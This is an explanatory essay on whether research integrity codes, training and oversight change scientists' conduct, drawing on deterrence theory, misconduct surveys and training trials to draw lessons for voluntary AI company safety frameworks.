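# Do research integrity codes change behavior? The evidence from science and what it predicts for voluntary AI safety frameworks

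## What integrity codes are and how they could change conduct

Research integrity codes are written standards of honest and careful research, issued by universities, funders, academies and governments. Most have no legal force, but many institutions back them with courses for researchers and an office that investigates complaints. Researchers have studied in several ways whether any of this changes what scientists do. Their results also bear on AI companies, which have begun to publish safety policies for their most capable systems and ask the public to trust that they will follow them.

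The most serious breaches are called research misconduct. The term has a legal meaning in the United States because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose agencies fund much of the country's biomedical research, attaches conditions to its funding. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which covers allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onward, limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, usually shortened to FFP. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without proper credit. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count. To make a finding of misconduct,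 an institution must show it is more likely than not that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice in the field and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

Questionable research practices fall below that threshold. They are lesser breaches of good practice, such as leaving out a study's flaws or not publishing valid negative results. ALLEA's *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), the common code of Europe's academies, lists many of them, including misusing statistics to suggest significance, citing selectively and splitting one study into several papers. The border is partly a matter of convention. HHS does not count self-plagiarism or authorship disputes as misconduct, while ALLEA considers unacknowledged republication of one's own work and manipulation of authorship unacceptable. *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices,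 and research climate* (Nazarovets, 2026), a review of 229 survey and interview studies, describes the lesser breaches as more common than FFP and often part of routine work. A code could plausibly reduce these breaches a lot without reducing fraud, or the reverse.

An integrity code is a written standard of research conduct issued by a university, funder, academy or government. Integrity training means courses in the responsible conduct of research, which funders often require. An oversight body is an office or board that receives allegations of misconduct, investigates them or reviews investigations. In the United States, universities investigate their own staff first and a federal office reviews the result. Resnik and Master (2013) point out in *Policies and Initiatives Aimed at Addressing Research Misconduct in High-Income Countries* that this system has a weakness, because a university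 may want to avoid a finding that would reduce its funding or damage its reputation.

Soft law consists of written norms that a body adopts and expects people to follow but that no court or regulator can enforce. Hard law consists of rules that a public authority can enforce with legal penalties. Most integrity codes are soft law. The HHS rule is hard law. Under it, funding agencies may release research funds only to an institution with an active "research integrity assurance", a yearly certification that the institution has written procedures for handling allegations and follows them. A soft-law code can supply the standard in a hard-law case, because HHS lets investigators look to "commonly accepted professional codes or norms" when they judge whether a researcher departed from accepted practice.

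### How the codes spread

In 1980, misconduct cases at four major American research centers became public, and in 1981 Albert Gore, then a congressman, held the first hearing on the subject. Only about twelve American cases had become public since 1974, according to the official history by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A 1985 law required HHS to make funded institutions set up a process for reviewing reports of scientific fraud. The detailed rule and two federal offices followed in 1989, and the offices merged into ORI in 1992.

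The best-known dispute of the period shows how hard such rules were to apply. In 1986 the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and five co-authors published a paper in *Cell*. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in co-author Thereza Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, could not reconcile the laboratory notebooks with the published data. Tufts and MIT investigated her accusation and found no misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity later found fabrication and falsification, but a federal appeals panel overturned that finding in 1996. According to Resnik and Master, federal agencies used different definitions of misconduct for more than a decade before they settled on fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. They dropped a broader category, "other serious deviations" from accepted practice, as too vague to enforce. Denmark had a similar problem in 2003, when its dishonesty committee ruled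 against Bjørn Lomborg, who wrote *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. The science ministry threw out the ruling, partly because the definition of dishonesty was too vague, and new regulations narrowed the definition in 2005.

So the enforceable rules shrank to a small core, and the wider expectations went into codes and courses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required integrity training for the graduate students it funds since 1989, and the National Science Foundation added its own requirement in 2009. In December 2000, HHS tried to require training for all research staff on projects it supported, but it suspended the policy within three months. The international landmark was the World Conferences on Research Integrity's *Singapore Statement on Research Integrity* (2010), the work of 340 people from 51 countries. Its drafters called it "not a regulatory document" and hoped it would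 prompt governments and institutions to write fuller codes. Europe's academies and the European Science Foundation drew up a common code, which ALLEA revised in 2017 and 2023. A search across all 193 member states of the United Nations, published in 2023, found 52 national and 14 international codes. Of these, 46 national and 10 international codes covered the teaching of integrity, but only a few addressed how to assess whether the teaching worked.

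A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and on what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks began as public promises with no legal force. Their enforcement resembles that of integrity codes, in that the people bound by the promise wrote it (ALLEA calls its code a "framework for self-regulation"), hold most of the evidence on whether they kept it, and may gain from breaking it. Scientists have worked under this arrangement since the 1980s and AI companies for only a few years, which is the main reason to look at science first. The comparison is imperfect because a scientist who breaks a code has an employer and a funder above them, whereas a company that breaks its framework can rewrite it.

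### A model of the decision to break a rule

The economics of crime is a useful starting point for explaining why a written norm without legal force would change conduct. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offense if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. Suppose an offense brings Y and carries a penalty S with probability p. Someone indifferent to risk values it at (1 − p) × Y + p × (Y − S), which equals Y − p × S. If honest work would bring V, the person offends when Y − p × S > V. This is the same as G > p × S, where G = Y − V is the extra gain from offending.

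Becker swept everything else into a catch-all variable, which included the person's willingness to do something illegal. He remarked that greater law-abidingness due to "education" would lower the number of offenses, and left it there. Codes and courses live in that remark. Grasmick and Bursik (1990), in *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, took the catch-all apart. They argued that shame, which people impose on themselves, and embarrassment, which comes from losing the respect of others, are costs just as fines are, and that each can be more or less certain and more or less severe. Adding a term N for the cost of breaking the norm gives the version that fits research:

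G > p × S + N

Here p is the detection probability, the chance that someone notices and establishes a given breach, and S is the sanction. Part of N does not depend on p because, as Grasmick and Bursik note, a person can feel ashamed of something the authorities never discover. Reputation suffers only if colleagues find out, though they may hear of a breach long before any official does.

The evidence for N in that study is suggestive. The two sociologists interviewed 360 adults in one American city in 1985 about tax cheating, petty theft and drunk driving. Those who expected to feel ashamed, and those who expected legal punishment, thought they were less likely to commit each of the three offenses in future. The results for embarrassment fitted the model less well. The study did not measure whether people went on to offend. *Shame, Embarrassment, and Formal Sanction Threats* (Cochran, Chamlin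 and colleagues, 1999) extended this approach to academic dishonesty.

*Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law* (Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey, 1991) offers evidence on whether a campaign can raise N. It compares surveys of Oklahoma City residents from 1982 and 1989, before and after the start of an anti-littering campaign. The share who strongly agreed that they would feel guilty about littering rose from 37% to 67%, and the share certain of losing others' respect rose from 8% to 21%. The share who said they would probably litter fell from 39% to 31%. The campaign was surely not the only thing that changed over those seven years. Even if the campaign caused all of these changes, a 30-point rise in expected guilt came with an 8-point fall in intended littering, so a study finding that training changed scientists' attitudes is not a reason to expect an equal change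 in their conduct.

In this model, codes and training affect N, oversight affects p and S, and reward systems (hiring, promotion, grants) affect G. The example below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of career value, for a researcher tempted to drop inconvenient data to make a result look cleaner.

| Situation | G | p | S | N | p × S + N | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5% | 200 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
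| Training raises N | 20 | 5% | 200 | 12 | 22 | No |
| Oversight doubles detection | 20 | 10% | 200 | 5 | 25 | No |
| Sanction doubles | 20 | 5% | 400 | 5 | 25 | No |
| Rewards depend less on the result | 12 | 5% | 200 | 5 | 15 | No |
| Permanent job at stake, with training and doubled detection | 40 | 10% | 200 | 12 | 32 | Yes |

Every intervention works at the starting point because this researcher is close to the threshold. Someone with a strong conscience never gets near it and behaves the same with or without a code. Someone whose chance of a permanent job depends on one result may not be swayed even by training and better detection combined. A trial could therefore find an average effect of zero even if a code changed the behavior of a small group in the middle, and a small trial would probably miss that effect.

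Doubling detection and doubling the sanction have equal effects in the table only because it assumes the researcher is indifferent to risk. Becker reports estimates for seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually mattered more than the size of the punishment, and he cites a judge's opinion to the same effect. He also explains that authorities tend to raise penalties instead because catching people costs money, while a heavier penalty for the few who are caught can be cheap. Sanctions in science can be heavy. On 5 November 2026 China's National Health Commission announced 12 cases involving paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. According to 科学网's *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026), several of the main authors are barred from publicly funded research projects for ten years. A ban of that length deters very little if researchers think the chance of detection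 is close to zero.

The calculation is different for questionable practices. Suppose leaving a weakness out of a paper is worth 2 units, with a 1% chance of detection and a sanction of 10. Then p × S is only 0.1, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from N. Codes and training should therefore have the most scope to change behavior here. But N may also be hardest to raise here, since people feel little shame about a practice that all their colleagues follow.

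The terms also move together. *The economics of scientific misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) uses a theoretical model of research and publication to show that strong pressure to publish may reduce misconduct, because it also gives scientists more reason to scrutinize one another, so p rises with G. In the same model, making checking easier may change the type of research people do without reducing misconduct.

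The approach assumes that people weigh up a breach before committing it, and some evidence does not fit that assumption well. Nazarovets describes a study by Kalichman, who asked research integrity officers which good practices had been missing when misconduct occurred. They cited weak supervision, poor data management and limited oversight, and many of the researchers involved had already completed ethics training. If that is typical, a code may do more good by prompting a laboratory to keep proper records than by appealing to researchers' consciences.

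### Four ways to measure misconduct, and what each misses

Testing any of this requires measuring conduct, but people who break rules tend to hide it. Studies rely mostly on four measures.

Self-report is the most common method. Researchers answer a questionnaire, usually anonymous, about what they or their colleagues have done. This can reveal breaches that left no trace, including most questionable research practices. But Nazarovets notes that people underreport serious violations when asked directly, because they fear the consequences and want to look good. Training can also change how many breaches people report without changing what they do. It may teach them that an old habit was a breach, which raises the number, or make them more embarrassed to admit it, which lowers the number.

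Retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers, are public and easy to count, but they usually happen because somebody looked for problems. The Transmitter's *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies* (2026) describes a typical route, in which an internal investigation at the University of Maryland found duplicated images and other problems with the data, and the retractions followed. Retractions can also follow honest mistakes, and ALLEA's code calls on authors and publishers to retract promptly where necessary, so a journal that followed the code could end up with more of them. There is also a long lag between a breach and its announcement. One of the Chinese cases that 科学网 reported in 2026 concerned a paper from 2017, so an evaluation of a policy introduced in 2020 that counted cases by year of announcement would wrongly place that breach after the policy.

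Screening avoids some of these problems. Investigators apply the same test to a set of published papers, looking for duplicated images, copied text or impossible statistics. Nobody has to complain first, and investigators can screen papers from before and after a reform in the same way. Screening misses plausible invented data and unpublished results. It also cannot establish intent, which the American definition of misconduct requires. And if authors learn what the test looks for, they can cheat in some other way, so a fall in duplicated images might mean more honesty or better forgery.

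Compliance records show whether researchers or institutions did a specific thing that a rule required, such as registering a clinical trial before it began or posting its results on time. They suit rules whose breach an outsider can establish from public records, and they often cover everyone to whom the rule applies. But they show little about how well the thing was done. A university can file its yearly integrity assurance with HHS and still handle allegations badly, and a researcher can post results by the deadline but choose the analysis that makes them look best. Most of the conduct that integrity codes call for, especially honesty, leaves no such record.

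Counts of detected cases are especially unreliable, because the reforms that should reduce misconduct also tend to uncover more of it. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 researchers (2%) commit misconduct and the authorities detect 5% of them, or 10 cases. If a new code and a better oversight body then halve the number who commit misconduct to 100 and triple the detection rate to 15%, the count rises to 15 cases.

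The number of detected cases is the number of researchers times the share who commit misconduct times the share of those who are caught. If misconduct halves but the detection rate at least doubles, the count does not fall. The count can also fall while misconduct rises. Among 10,000 researchers, if misconduct doubles from 2% to 4% while neglect of the integrity office cuts detection from 5% to 2%, the count drops from 10 to 8 and the institution looks more honest than before. The dozen American cases between 1974 and 1981 are weak evidence of how honest scientists were in those years, since no central office was collecting reports.

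Detected cases may also be unrepresentative of misconduct as a whole. In Lacetera and Zirulia's model, star scientists are more likely to misbehave than average ones and less likely to be caught. If that holds outside the model, a university that based its training on a profile of known offenders would aim it at the wrong people. A study can avoid this problem by holding detection fixed, for instance by screening old and new papers with the same method, or by comparing two groups of researchers who face the same scrutiny and differ only in whether they had the code or the course.

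## What surveys of researchers show

Much of the evidence on how often scientists break the rules comes from asking them. In 2020, a team based in Amsterdam ran the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The team tried to reach every academic researcher at the country's 15 universities and 7 university medical centers, sending 63,778 emails and receiving 6,813 completed questionnaires. A market research company handled the addresses, so the team never knew who had answered. Respondents answered questions about fabrication, falsification and eleven questionable research practices over the previous three years, and about circumstances that might influence their behavior, such as pressure to publish, mentoring and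 the chance of being caught.

### Asking about fraud without learning who committed it

Few people will admit to making up data, even in an anonymous questionnaire. The Dutch team therefore used randomized response for the questions on fabrication and falsification. This method randomly instructs each respondent either to answer truthfully or to give a fixed reply, and only the respondent knows which instruction they received. A "yes" reveals little about any one person, but researchers know the odds of each instruction, so they can estimate how common the behavior is in the group.

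One common version uses two dice. In *Estimating the prevalence of food risk increasing behaviours in UK kitchens*, respondents followed these steps for each question:

1. Roll two dice out of the interviewer's sight and add up the numbers.
2. If the total is 2, 3 or 4, answer yes whatever the truth is. This happens one time in six.
3. If the total is between 5 and 10, answer truthfully. This happens three times in four.
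4. If the total is 11 or 12, answer no whatever the truth is. This happens one time in twelve.

Let π be the share of people who have done the thing in question and λ the share who answer yes. Then λ = 1/6 + (3/4) × π, which rearranges to π = (λ − 1/6) ÷ (3/4). Suppose 1,000 researchers follow these steps and 199 answer yes. About 167 of those answers are forced, and the other 32 come from the 750 or so people who had to answer truthfully, so the estimate of π is 32 out of 750, or 4.3%. Someone who saw one person's yes would still learn little about that person, because only about one in five of those who answered yes would have done it.

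This protection makes the estimate less precise. If 6,813 people answered a direct question and 4.3% said yes, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point either way. With these dice it would be about 1.3 points, because the dice produce most of the yes answers.

Using randomized response, Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 5.7%), 4.2% had falsified data or results (2.8% to 5.6%), and 8.3% had done at least one. These intervals are so wide that the fabrication estimate would have to fall by almost half in a second survey of the same size before anyone could distinguish the change from sampling noise. If a new code cut fraud by a fifth, repeating the survey would probably not detect it.

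The Dutch estimates are more than ten times higher than those from a Norwegian survey that asked directly. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, contacted 31,206 researchers in 2018 and received 7,291 complete answers. Only 12 people admitted fabricating data in the previous three years (0.2%) and 19 admitted falsifying it (0.3%). The randomized response method used in the Dutch survey may have drawn more honest answers, but it may also have added errors.

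In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) recruited 6,505 people on an online marketplace for small jobs and had them play dice games in which they could cheat to win a $2 bonus. In one game the researchers could identify the cheaters from the recorded rolls, and in the other they could estimate how many there were from the laws of chance. They then asked the players whether they had cheated, either directly or with a form of randomized response. The version with forced answers did no better than the direct question. Another variant drew more confessions, but some of them came from people who had not cheated. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried randomized response in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and concluded that respondents were either unable or unwilling to follow the instructions. An older review was more favorable to randomized response,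 but it covered mostly face-to-face and paper studies, and the Dutch survey was online.

Small mistakes in answering can distort the estimate a lot when the behavior is rare. With the dice above, if 3 in 100 honest researchers ticked yes by mistake when they should have answered truthfully, the estimated rate would rise by about 3 points, which is most of the Dutch figure. If one in twenty people refused to give a forced yes because it feels like confessing, the estimate would fall by about 1 point. Academics are presumably better at following such instructions than the general public, and those who pretested the Dutch questionnaire thought a video explaining the method was unnecessary. Still, it seems reasonable to treat the Norwegian figure as probably too low and the Dutch one as possibly too high. Earlier survey estimates of misconduct, mostly 2% to 3%, fall in between.

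### Everyday breaches and what goes with them

The Dutch team asked respondents directly how often they had engaged in each questionable practice, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and counted 5 or more as frequent. By that definition, 51.3% frequently engaged in at least one. The most common were not submitting valid negative studies for publication (17.5%), leaving flaws and limitations out of publications (17.0%) and supervising junior colleagues insufficiently (15.0%).

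The headline figure depends heavily on how many practices the survey lists, since no single practice reached 18%. Kaiser and colleagues point out that other surveys do not typically count items such as poor supervision or inadequate note-taking. Their own figure of 40% for Norway covers nine practices and includes anyone who had done one of them even once in three years. Neither figure means much as a national score, and comparing them provides no evidence of which country's code works better.

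The associations are more informative. Gopalakrishna and colleagues report them as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a behavior in two groups. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so if 8.3% of researchers commit misconduct, the odds are 8.3 ÷ 91.7, or about 0.09. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the behavior is less common in the first group. Here the two groups are researchers who differ by one standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) on some scale and are otherwise alike on the things the team measured.

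| One standard deviation higher on | Odds ratio for fabrication or falsification | Odds ratio for a frequent questionable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribing to scientific norms | 0.79 (0.63–1.00) | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) |
| Expecting reviewers to detect breaches | 0.62 (0.44–0.88) | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) |
| Feeling pressure to publish | 1.09 (0.75–1.59) | 1.22 (1.14–1.30) |
| Believing that peers follow the norms | 1.20 (0.85–1.65) | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) |

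Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Relative to the average misconduct rate of 8.3%, an odds ratio of 0.79 for scientific norms corresponds to a rate of about 6.7%, and 0.62 for expecting detection corresponds to about 5.3%. When a behavior is common, odds ratios can make changes in its rate look larger than they are. The ratio of 1.22 for publication pressure corresponds to a rise in the rate of questionable practices from 51.3% to about 56%, not to 22% more people engaging in them.

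These results fit the model of rule-breaking, G > p × S + N, fairly well. Researchers who thought detection was more likely (a higher p) reported less fraud but no fewer questionable practices, for which p × S is tiny. Commitment to norms, which is part of N, was associated with less of both. Pressure to publish, which raises G, was associated with more questionable practices.

There are reasons to be careful about this picture. Oddly, the answers to the detection questions correlated only with fraud, although the questions were about questionable practices. Expecting collaborators to notice breaches was not associated with either outcome, although collaborators are usually better placed to notice them than reviewers are. The absence of a link between publication pressure and fraud may just reflect the noise that randomized response adds, because the interval of 0.75 to 1.59 includes the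 1.22 found for questionable practices. The association between norms and fraud is borderline, with an interval that reaches 1.00.

### Do researchers know their code?

The Dutch results suggest that most researchers already agree with the principles a code would teach them. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated their own subscription to scientific norms at 6.1 on average and their peers' adherence at 4.2. The gap appeared in every field and at every rank, though some of it is probably self-flattery. A statement of principles can do little to raise an average of 6.1. It may be more useful to improve how researchers see their peers' conduct, since a researcher who thinks that colleagues ignore a norm has less reputation to lose by ignoring it too.

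Agreeing with the principles is also different from knowing the rules. *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter* (Hofmann, Thoresen and Holm, 2023) reports the results of a questionnaire given to first-year PhD candidates at the University of Oslo's medical faculty in eight of the years from 2010 to 2020. Of 752 candidates, 536 replied. The faculty has clear integrity policies and makes integrity training compulsory for master's and doctoral students, yet only 28.8% of the candidates said they knew their department's written policies. Uncertainty about specific policies grew from 2010 to 2015, the period in which the survey asked about them. The share who were unsure whether their department had a written policy on fabricating data rose from 43.4% to 64.4%. Of 94 people who had finished their doctorates in 2019, 12 said they had not known whom to ask about an integrity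 question.

Attitudes barely changed over the decade, and they started high, which made improvement hard to see. On a scale of general attitudes from 6 to 30, first-year candidates averaged 26.9, compared with 27.8 for the 2019 graduates and 28.2 for a group who graduated in 2016. The lowest-scoring item was that it is never appropriate to try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. First-year candidates' agreement with it averaged 3.8 out of 5.

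The survey could not have detected an improvement or a decline in conduct, because only 1.1% of candidates, about six people over the whole period, admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Problems with authorship were reported more often. In the previous twelve months, 12.8% of candidates had experienced unethical pressure over who should be an author or in what order, and 26.6% of the 2019 graduates had experienced it at some point during their doctorates. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that supervisors and research groups may matter as much as formal teaching, which would help explain why so little changed during a decade of compulsory courses.

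All Dutch universities and research institutes have adopted the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which took its current form in 2018 and contains 61 standards. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code* (Pet, Tijdink and colleagues, 2026) reports how 332 PhD candidates in medicine and science at Leiden University rated the standards while preparing for a compulsory integrity course. Each candidate rated half of the standards, and the researchers asked candidates not to read the code beforehand. The study therefore shows what candidates thought of the standards, but not how many already knew the code.

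The researchers surveyed generally found the code's standards sensible, with 83% of ratings for clarity and 77% of ratings for relevance at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some standards did worse. About a quarter of the researchers found the rule against making an accusation "that you know or should have known to be incorrect" unclear, and a third saw no need for a rule against taking on tasks outside one's expertise.

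The candidates were stricter than the code, which sorts breaches into research misconduct, questionable practices and minor shortcomings. Their most common answer was more severe than the code's category for 34 of the 61 standards, and it was more lenient for only one. For example, 73% regarded withholding data from a misconduct investigation as misconduct, although the code lists it as a minor shortcoming. These candidates had little to learn from the code about how seriously to take a breach, and reading it might have made them more relaxed about some breaches.

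Strict standards were not always followed. A third of respondents had often seen breaches of the rule that every author must make a real intellectual contribution, and a third had often seen failures to make data public where possible. The second figure is consistent with the Dutch national survey. *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* (Gopalakrishna, Wicherts and colleagues, 2022) found that 99% of researchers reported citing sources accurately, but only 47% reported usually sharing their underlying data or computer code on open platforms.

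In the Leiden results, 48% of candidates in medicine had often seen undeserved authorship and only 11% called it misconduct. Among candidates in science, 22% had often seen it and 24% called it misconduct. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with people feeling less shame about a breach that everyone around them commits. The causation could also run the other way, with undeserved authorship spreading where people mind it less.

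A code can still affect researchers who have never read it. Dutch integrity committees refer to the Dutch code when they investigate allegations, and the code sets out duties for institutions as well as individuals. Surveys of awareness don't measure these effects.

### Training and mentoring

Anderson and colleagues (2007) used a much older American survey, from 2002, to study which kinds of mentoring and training are associated with good behavior. The survey was sent to 7,760 scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, and 43% of the 4,160 early-career researchers and 52% of the 3,600 mid-career researchers responded. The team looked at eight categories of ethically problematic behavior.

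Early-career scientists trained in research ethics reported more problematic behavior in handling data than those without such training. Mid-career scientists who had received both separate ethics courses and ethics teaching within other courses reported less misbehavior involving policy, use of funds and cutting corners.

Early-career researchers also reported less misbehavior if their mentors had discussed ethics and research with them or supported them personally, and more if their mentors had advised them on finances and professional survival. Among mid-career researchers, ethics mentoring was associated with fewer breaches of policy.

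Training may have changed only what young scientists reported, and laboratories with known problems may have sent more people on courses, so the results don't show that ethics courses make them careless with data. The mentoring results have been somewhat more consistent. In the Dutch survey, survival mentoring was again associated with more questionable practices and responsible mentoring with fewer, but the differences were tiny and neither type had any clear link with fabrication or falsification. The mentoring results don't establish causation either, because ambitious students may seek out mentors who teach them how to get ahead.

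### Who answers, and what their answers can prove

Researchers who complete an integrity survey may differ from those who ignore it. The 6,813 Dutch responses amount to about 11% of the emails sent, and the response rate was only 21% even at the eight institutions that supported the survey. Suppose one researcher in ten answered and 4.3% of them had fabricated data. The national figure would be about 2.4% if the rest fabricated data at half that rate, and about 8.2% if they did so at twice that rate. The survey cannot rule out either figure. Respondents from institutions that supported the survey gave similar answers to those from institutions that did not, which is modestly reassuring.

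University leaders contributed to the low response. Ten of the fifteen universities did not urge their staff to take part. A research funder had put 3.8 million euros into the project, and its principal scientist, Gowri Gopalakrishna, said the universities "changed their minds" as it was starting, according to UKrant's *UG refuses to cooperate on national 'sloppy science' survey*. Cursor's *Eindhoven Executive Board also waived an active call for an integrity survey* reported that some universities thought a questionnaire was the wrong way to study such a sensitive topic and some found its approach too negative. Pesquisa FAPESP noted that Utrecht's president called the survey biased, even though its founder had assured university leaders that nobody would use it to rank them. Some of these objections may have been fair, but the institutions that adopt a code also control much of the access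 researchers need to test it.

Leiden avoided most of the problem by making its study part of a compulsory course, which raised participation to 73%. Even so, 98 of the 430 candidates who filled in the questionnaire declined to let the researchers use their answers.

Researchers' reluctance to admit misconduct probably changes over time, which makes it harder for surveys to track changes in misconduct itself. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found the highest estimate for fabrication or falsification in the life and medical sciences, at 10.4%, but could not tell whether these researchers misbehave more or are just more aware of the issue and willing to report it. A successful integrity campaign could easily raise awareness and willingness to report, and so increase reported misconduct even if actual misconduct did not rise.

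The direction of causation is an even bigger problem. Researchers who expect reviewers to catch breaches report less fraud, perhaps because fear of detection deters them. But researchers who have published invented data have also learned that reviewers miss it, which would produce the same odds ratio even if no one had ever been deterred. Likewise, people who cut corners may talk themselves into weaker norms afterwards, and people who want to look good may claim high standards and deny every breach. Surveying the same researchers repeatedly would help separate these explanations, but the Dutch team surveyed them only once.

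Finally, most of these surveys can't show how researchers would have behaved without the code. Every Dutch university had adopted the national code, and the survey's three-year window covered time before and after its 2018 revision. In Oslo, the policies and compulsory courses were already in place, so stable attitudes could mean that these measures achieved nothing or that they prevented a decline. Kaiser and colleagues doubt that Norway's Research Ethics Act has had the positive impact people assume, since they see no clear improvement on earlier surveys. But they acknowledge that surveys in this field differ too much in design to support firm conclusions about trends.

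*Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and Allum, 2024) analyzed a 2021 survey of 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe. Researchers who said their institution had no written statement on research integrity reported more questionable practices than those who knew of one, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Those who did not know whether a statement existed reported almost the same level as those who knew of one. Researchers at institutions with fair procedures for handling breaches reported slightly fewer questionable practices, while the availability of training made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for the working environment. Personal commitment to scientific norms had a stronger association with questionable practices than any of these. The findings about institutions rely on what respondents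 believed about them, and conscientious people are probably more likely to have looked up the policy.

Brooker and Allum also calculated how much of the variation in questionable practices lay between institutions, a measure that does not depend on anyone's knowledge of the rules. Less than 1% lay between institutions, and under 2% between countries. Taken at face value, researchers at an institution one standard deviation better than the average would report questionable practices only about a tenth of a standard deviation less often. The institutions presumably differed in their codes, courses and oversight bodies, so those differences are unlikely to have had a large effect on what researchers reported. However, the calculation cannot detect the effect of anything the institutions had in common. If nearly all of them had similar codes that improved everyone's conduct equally, the variation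 between institutions would still be close to zero.

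## Trials of research integrity training

Surveys cannot settle whether courses improve conduct, because the researchers who take them may differ from those who do not. A trial can avoid this problem by assigning the training at random. The trained and untrained groups should then be alike in most other ways, so any later difference between them is probably due to the course.

*Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (Marušić, Wager and colleagues, 2016) is a review for Cochrane, an organization best known for reviewing the evidence on medical treatments. It covers work published between 1990 and 2014 in any discipline. From 20,888 records, the reviewers included 31 studies with 9,571 participants, leaving out studies with no comparison group. Fifteen of the 31 studies assigned participants at random. Ten of these trials involved undergraduates,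 and only three involved scientists or journal authors.

The review team ranked outcomes from lowest to highest: whether participants liked the course, then changes in attitudes, in knowledge and skills, in behavior, and in whole organizations. Sixteen studies measured behavior. Fourteen of these looked at plagiarism, nearly always in student work, and two looked at how journal authors declared their contributions to a paper. No study measured change in an organization, and none dealt with fabrication or falsification, the other two offenses that make up research misconduct.

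Many of the studies were also weak. Only three of the 15 randomized trials described a sound randomization method. None described hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrolled participants, a precaution that stops them from steering keen students into the training group. All but one tested participants only after the training. Only one of the 16 studies without random assignment adjusted for differences between the groups. Members of the review team had taken part in two of the randomized trials, and they rated both at high risk of bias because they knew that nobody had hidden the assignments. Wager and Marušić explained in Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* that some articles gave only the number and length of the sessions, so nobody else could have repeated the course.

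Marušić and colleagues concluded that integrity training had some effect on attitudes, a minimal or short-lived effect on knowledge, and an uncertain effect on misconduct. They rated this evidence as very low quality. The effect on misconduct was uncertain because the studies were too few and too poor to settle the matter, not because the team found training useless.

The two authorship trials, both at one medical journal, tested a form instead of a course. They used the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. In the first, about a third of authors failed to meet the criteria when the form explained how many contributions were required, compared with more than 60% with either of two other forms. In the second, 76% of authors met the criteria when they could rate the extent of each contribution, compared with 39% when they could only answer yes or no.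 Wager and Marušić told Retraction Watch that small, cheap changes like these might together reduce misconduct more than compulsory training. That may be right, but the trials recorded only what authors wrote on the form, and an author who learns from the form how many contributions are enough can claim that many.

### Why plagiarism training did better

The Cochrane review found signs of better behavior only in plagiarism, especially when students did practical exercises or used text-matching software. This software compares a document with a large collection of other texts and reports what share of it matches.

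Schuetze (2004) reported a trial with about 75 American undergraduates. One group heard a 30-minute presentation, received handouts on citation and did a homework exercise in recognizing plagiarism. The other had the standard teaching. The first group's term papers contained an average of 2.57 citation problems, about a third fewer than the second group's 3.87. This was one of the few trials in which neither the students nor the assessors knew who had received the training. Students in the two groups may have talked to each other, but that would probably have narrowed the gap.

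Newton and colleagues ran a similar trial in Australia, published in 2014, with about 118 undergraduates. Half attended a short session on paraphrasing, plagiarism and patch-writing, which is copying a passage and changing a few words. Two assessors then marked a written assignment. The trained students scored better on referencing (3.49 against 2.54), avoiding patch-writing (4.30 against 3.77) and avoiding plagiarism (4.93 against 4.55). Training accounted for between 5% and 9% of the variation in marks.

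Other randomized trials found no benefit. Risquez and colleagues gave students a one-hour tutorial that did not reduce the copying they admitted to. Ballard divided about 96 students into four groups, which completed an academic integrity module, submitted work through Turnitin (a widely used text-matching program), did both or did neither. On average, about 12% of the text matched other sources among students who had taken the module, and about 15% among those who had not. Marušić and colleagues counted this result as a failure. However, the results varied so much from student to student that the margin of error on the 3-point difference is nearly 6 points either way, assuming groups of equal size. The results are therefore consistent both with a useless module and with one that reduced copying by a fifth or more.

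The software also measures plagiarism imperfectly. In a trial by Youmans, students required to cite sources averaged a 10.3% match, against 4.8% for students who were not. Quotations and references match other texts too, so part of that gap may come from proper citation.

In a British study by Rolfe, students received Turnitin feedback on their essays and revised them before the final submission. Compared with an earlier class, the share of essays with plagiarism from poor paraphrasing fell from 28% to 9%, but the share lacking citations rose from 32% to 59%. The share of students who plagiarized in some way rose from 72% to 80%. The students seem to have fixed the kind of problem that the software flags and neglected other problems.

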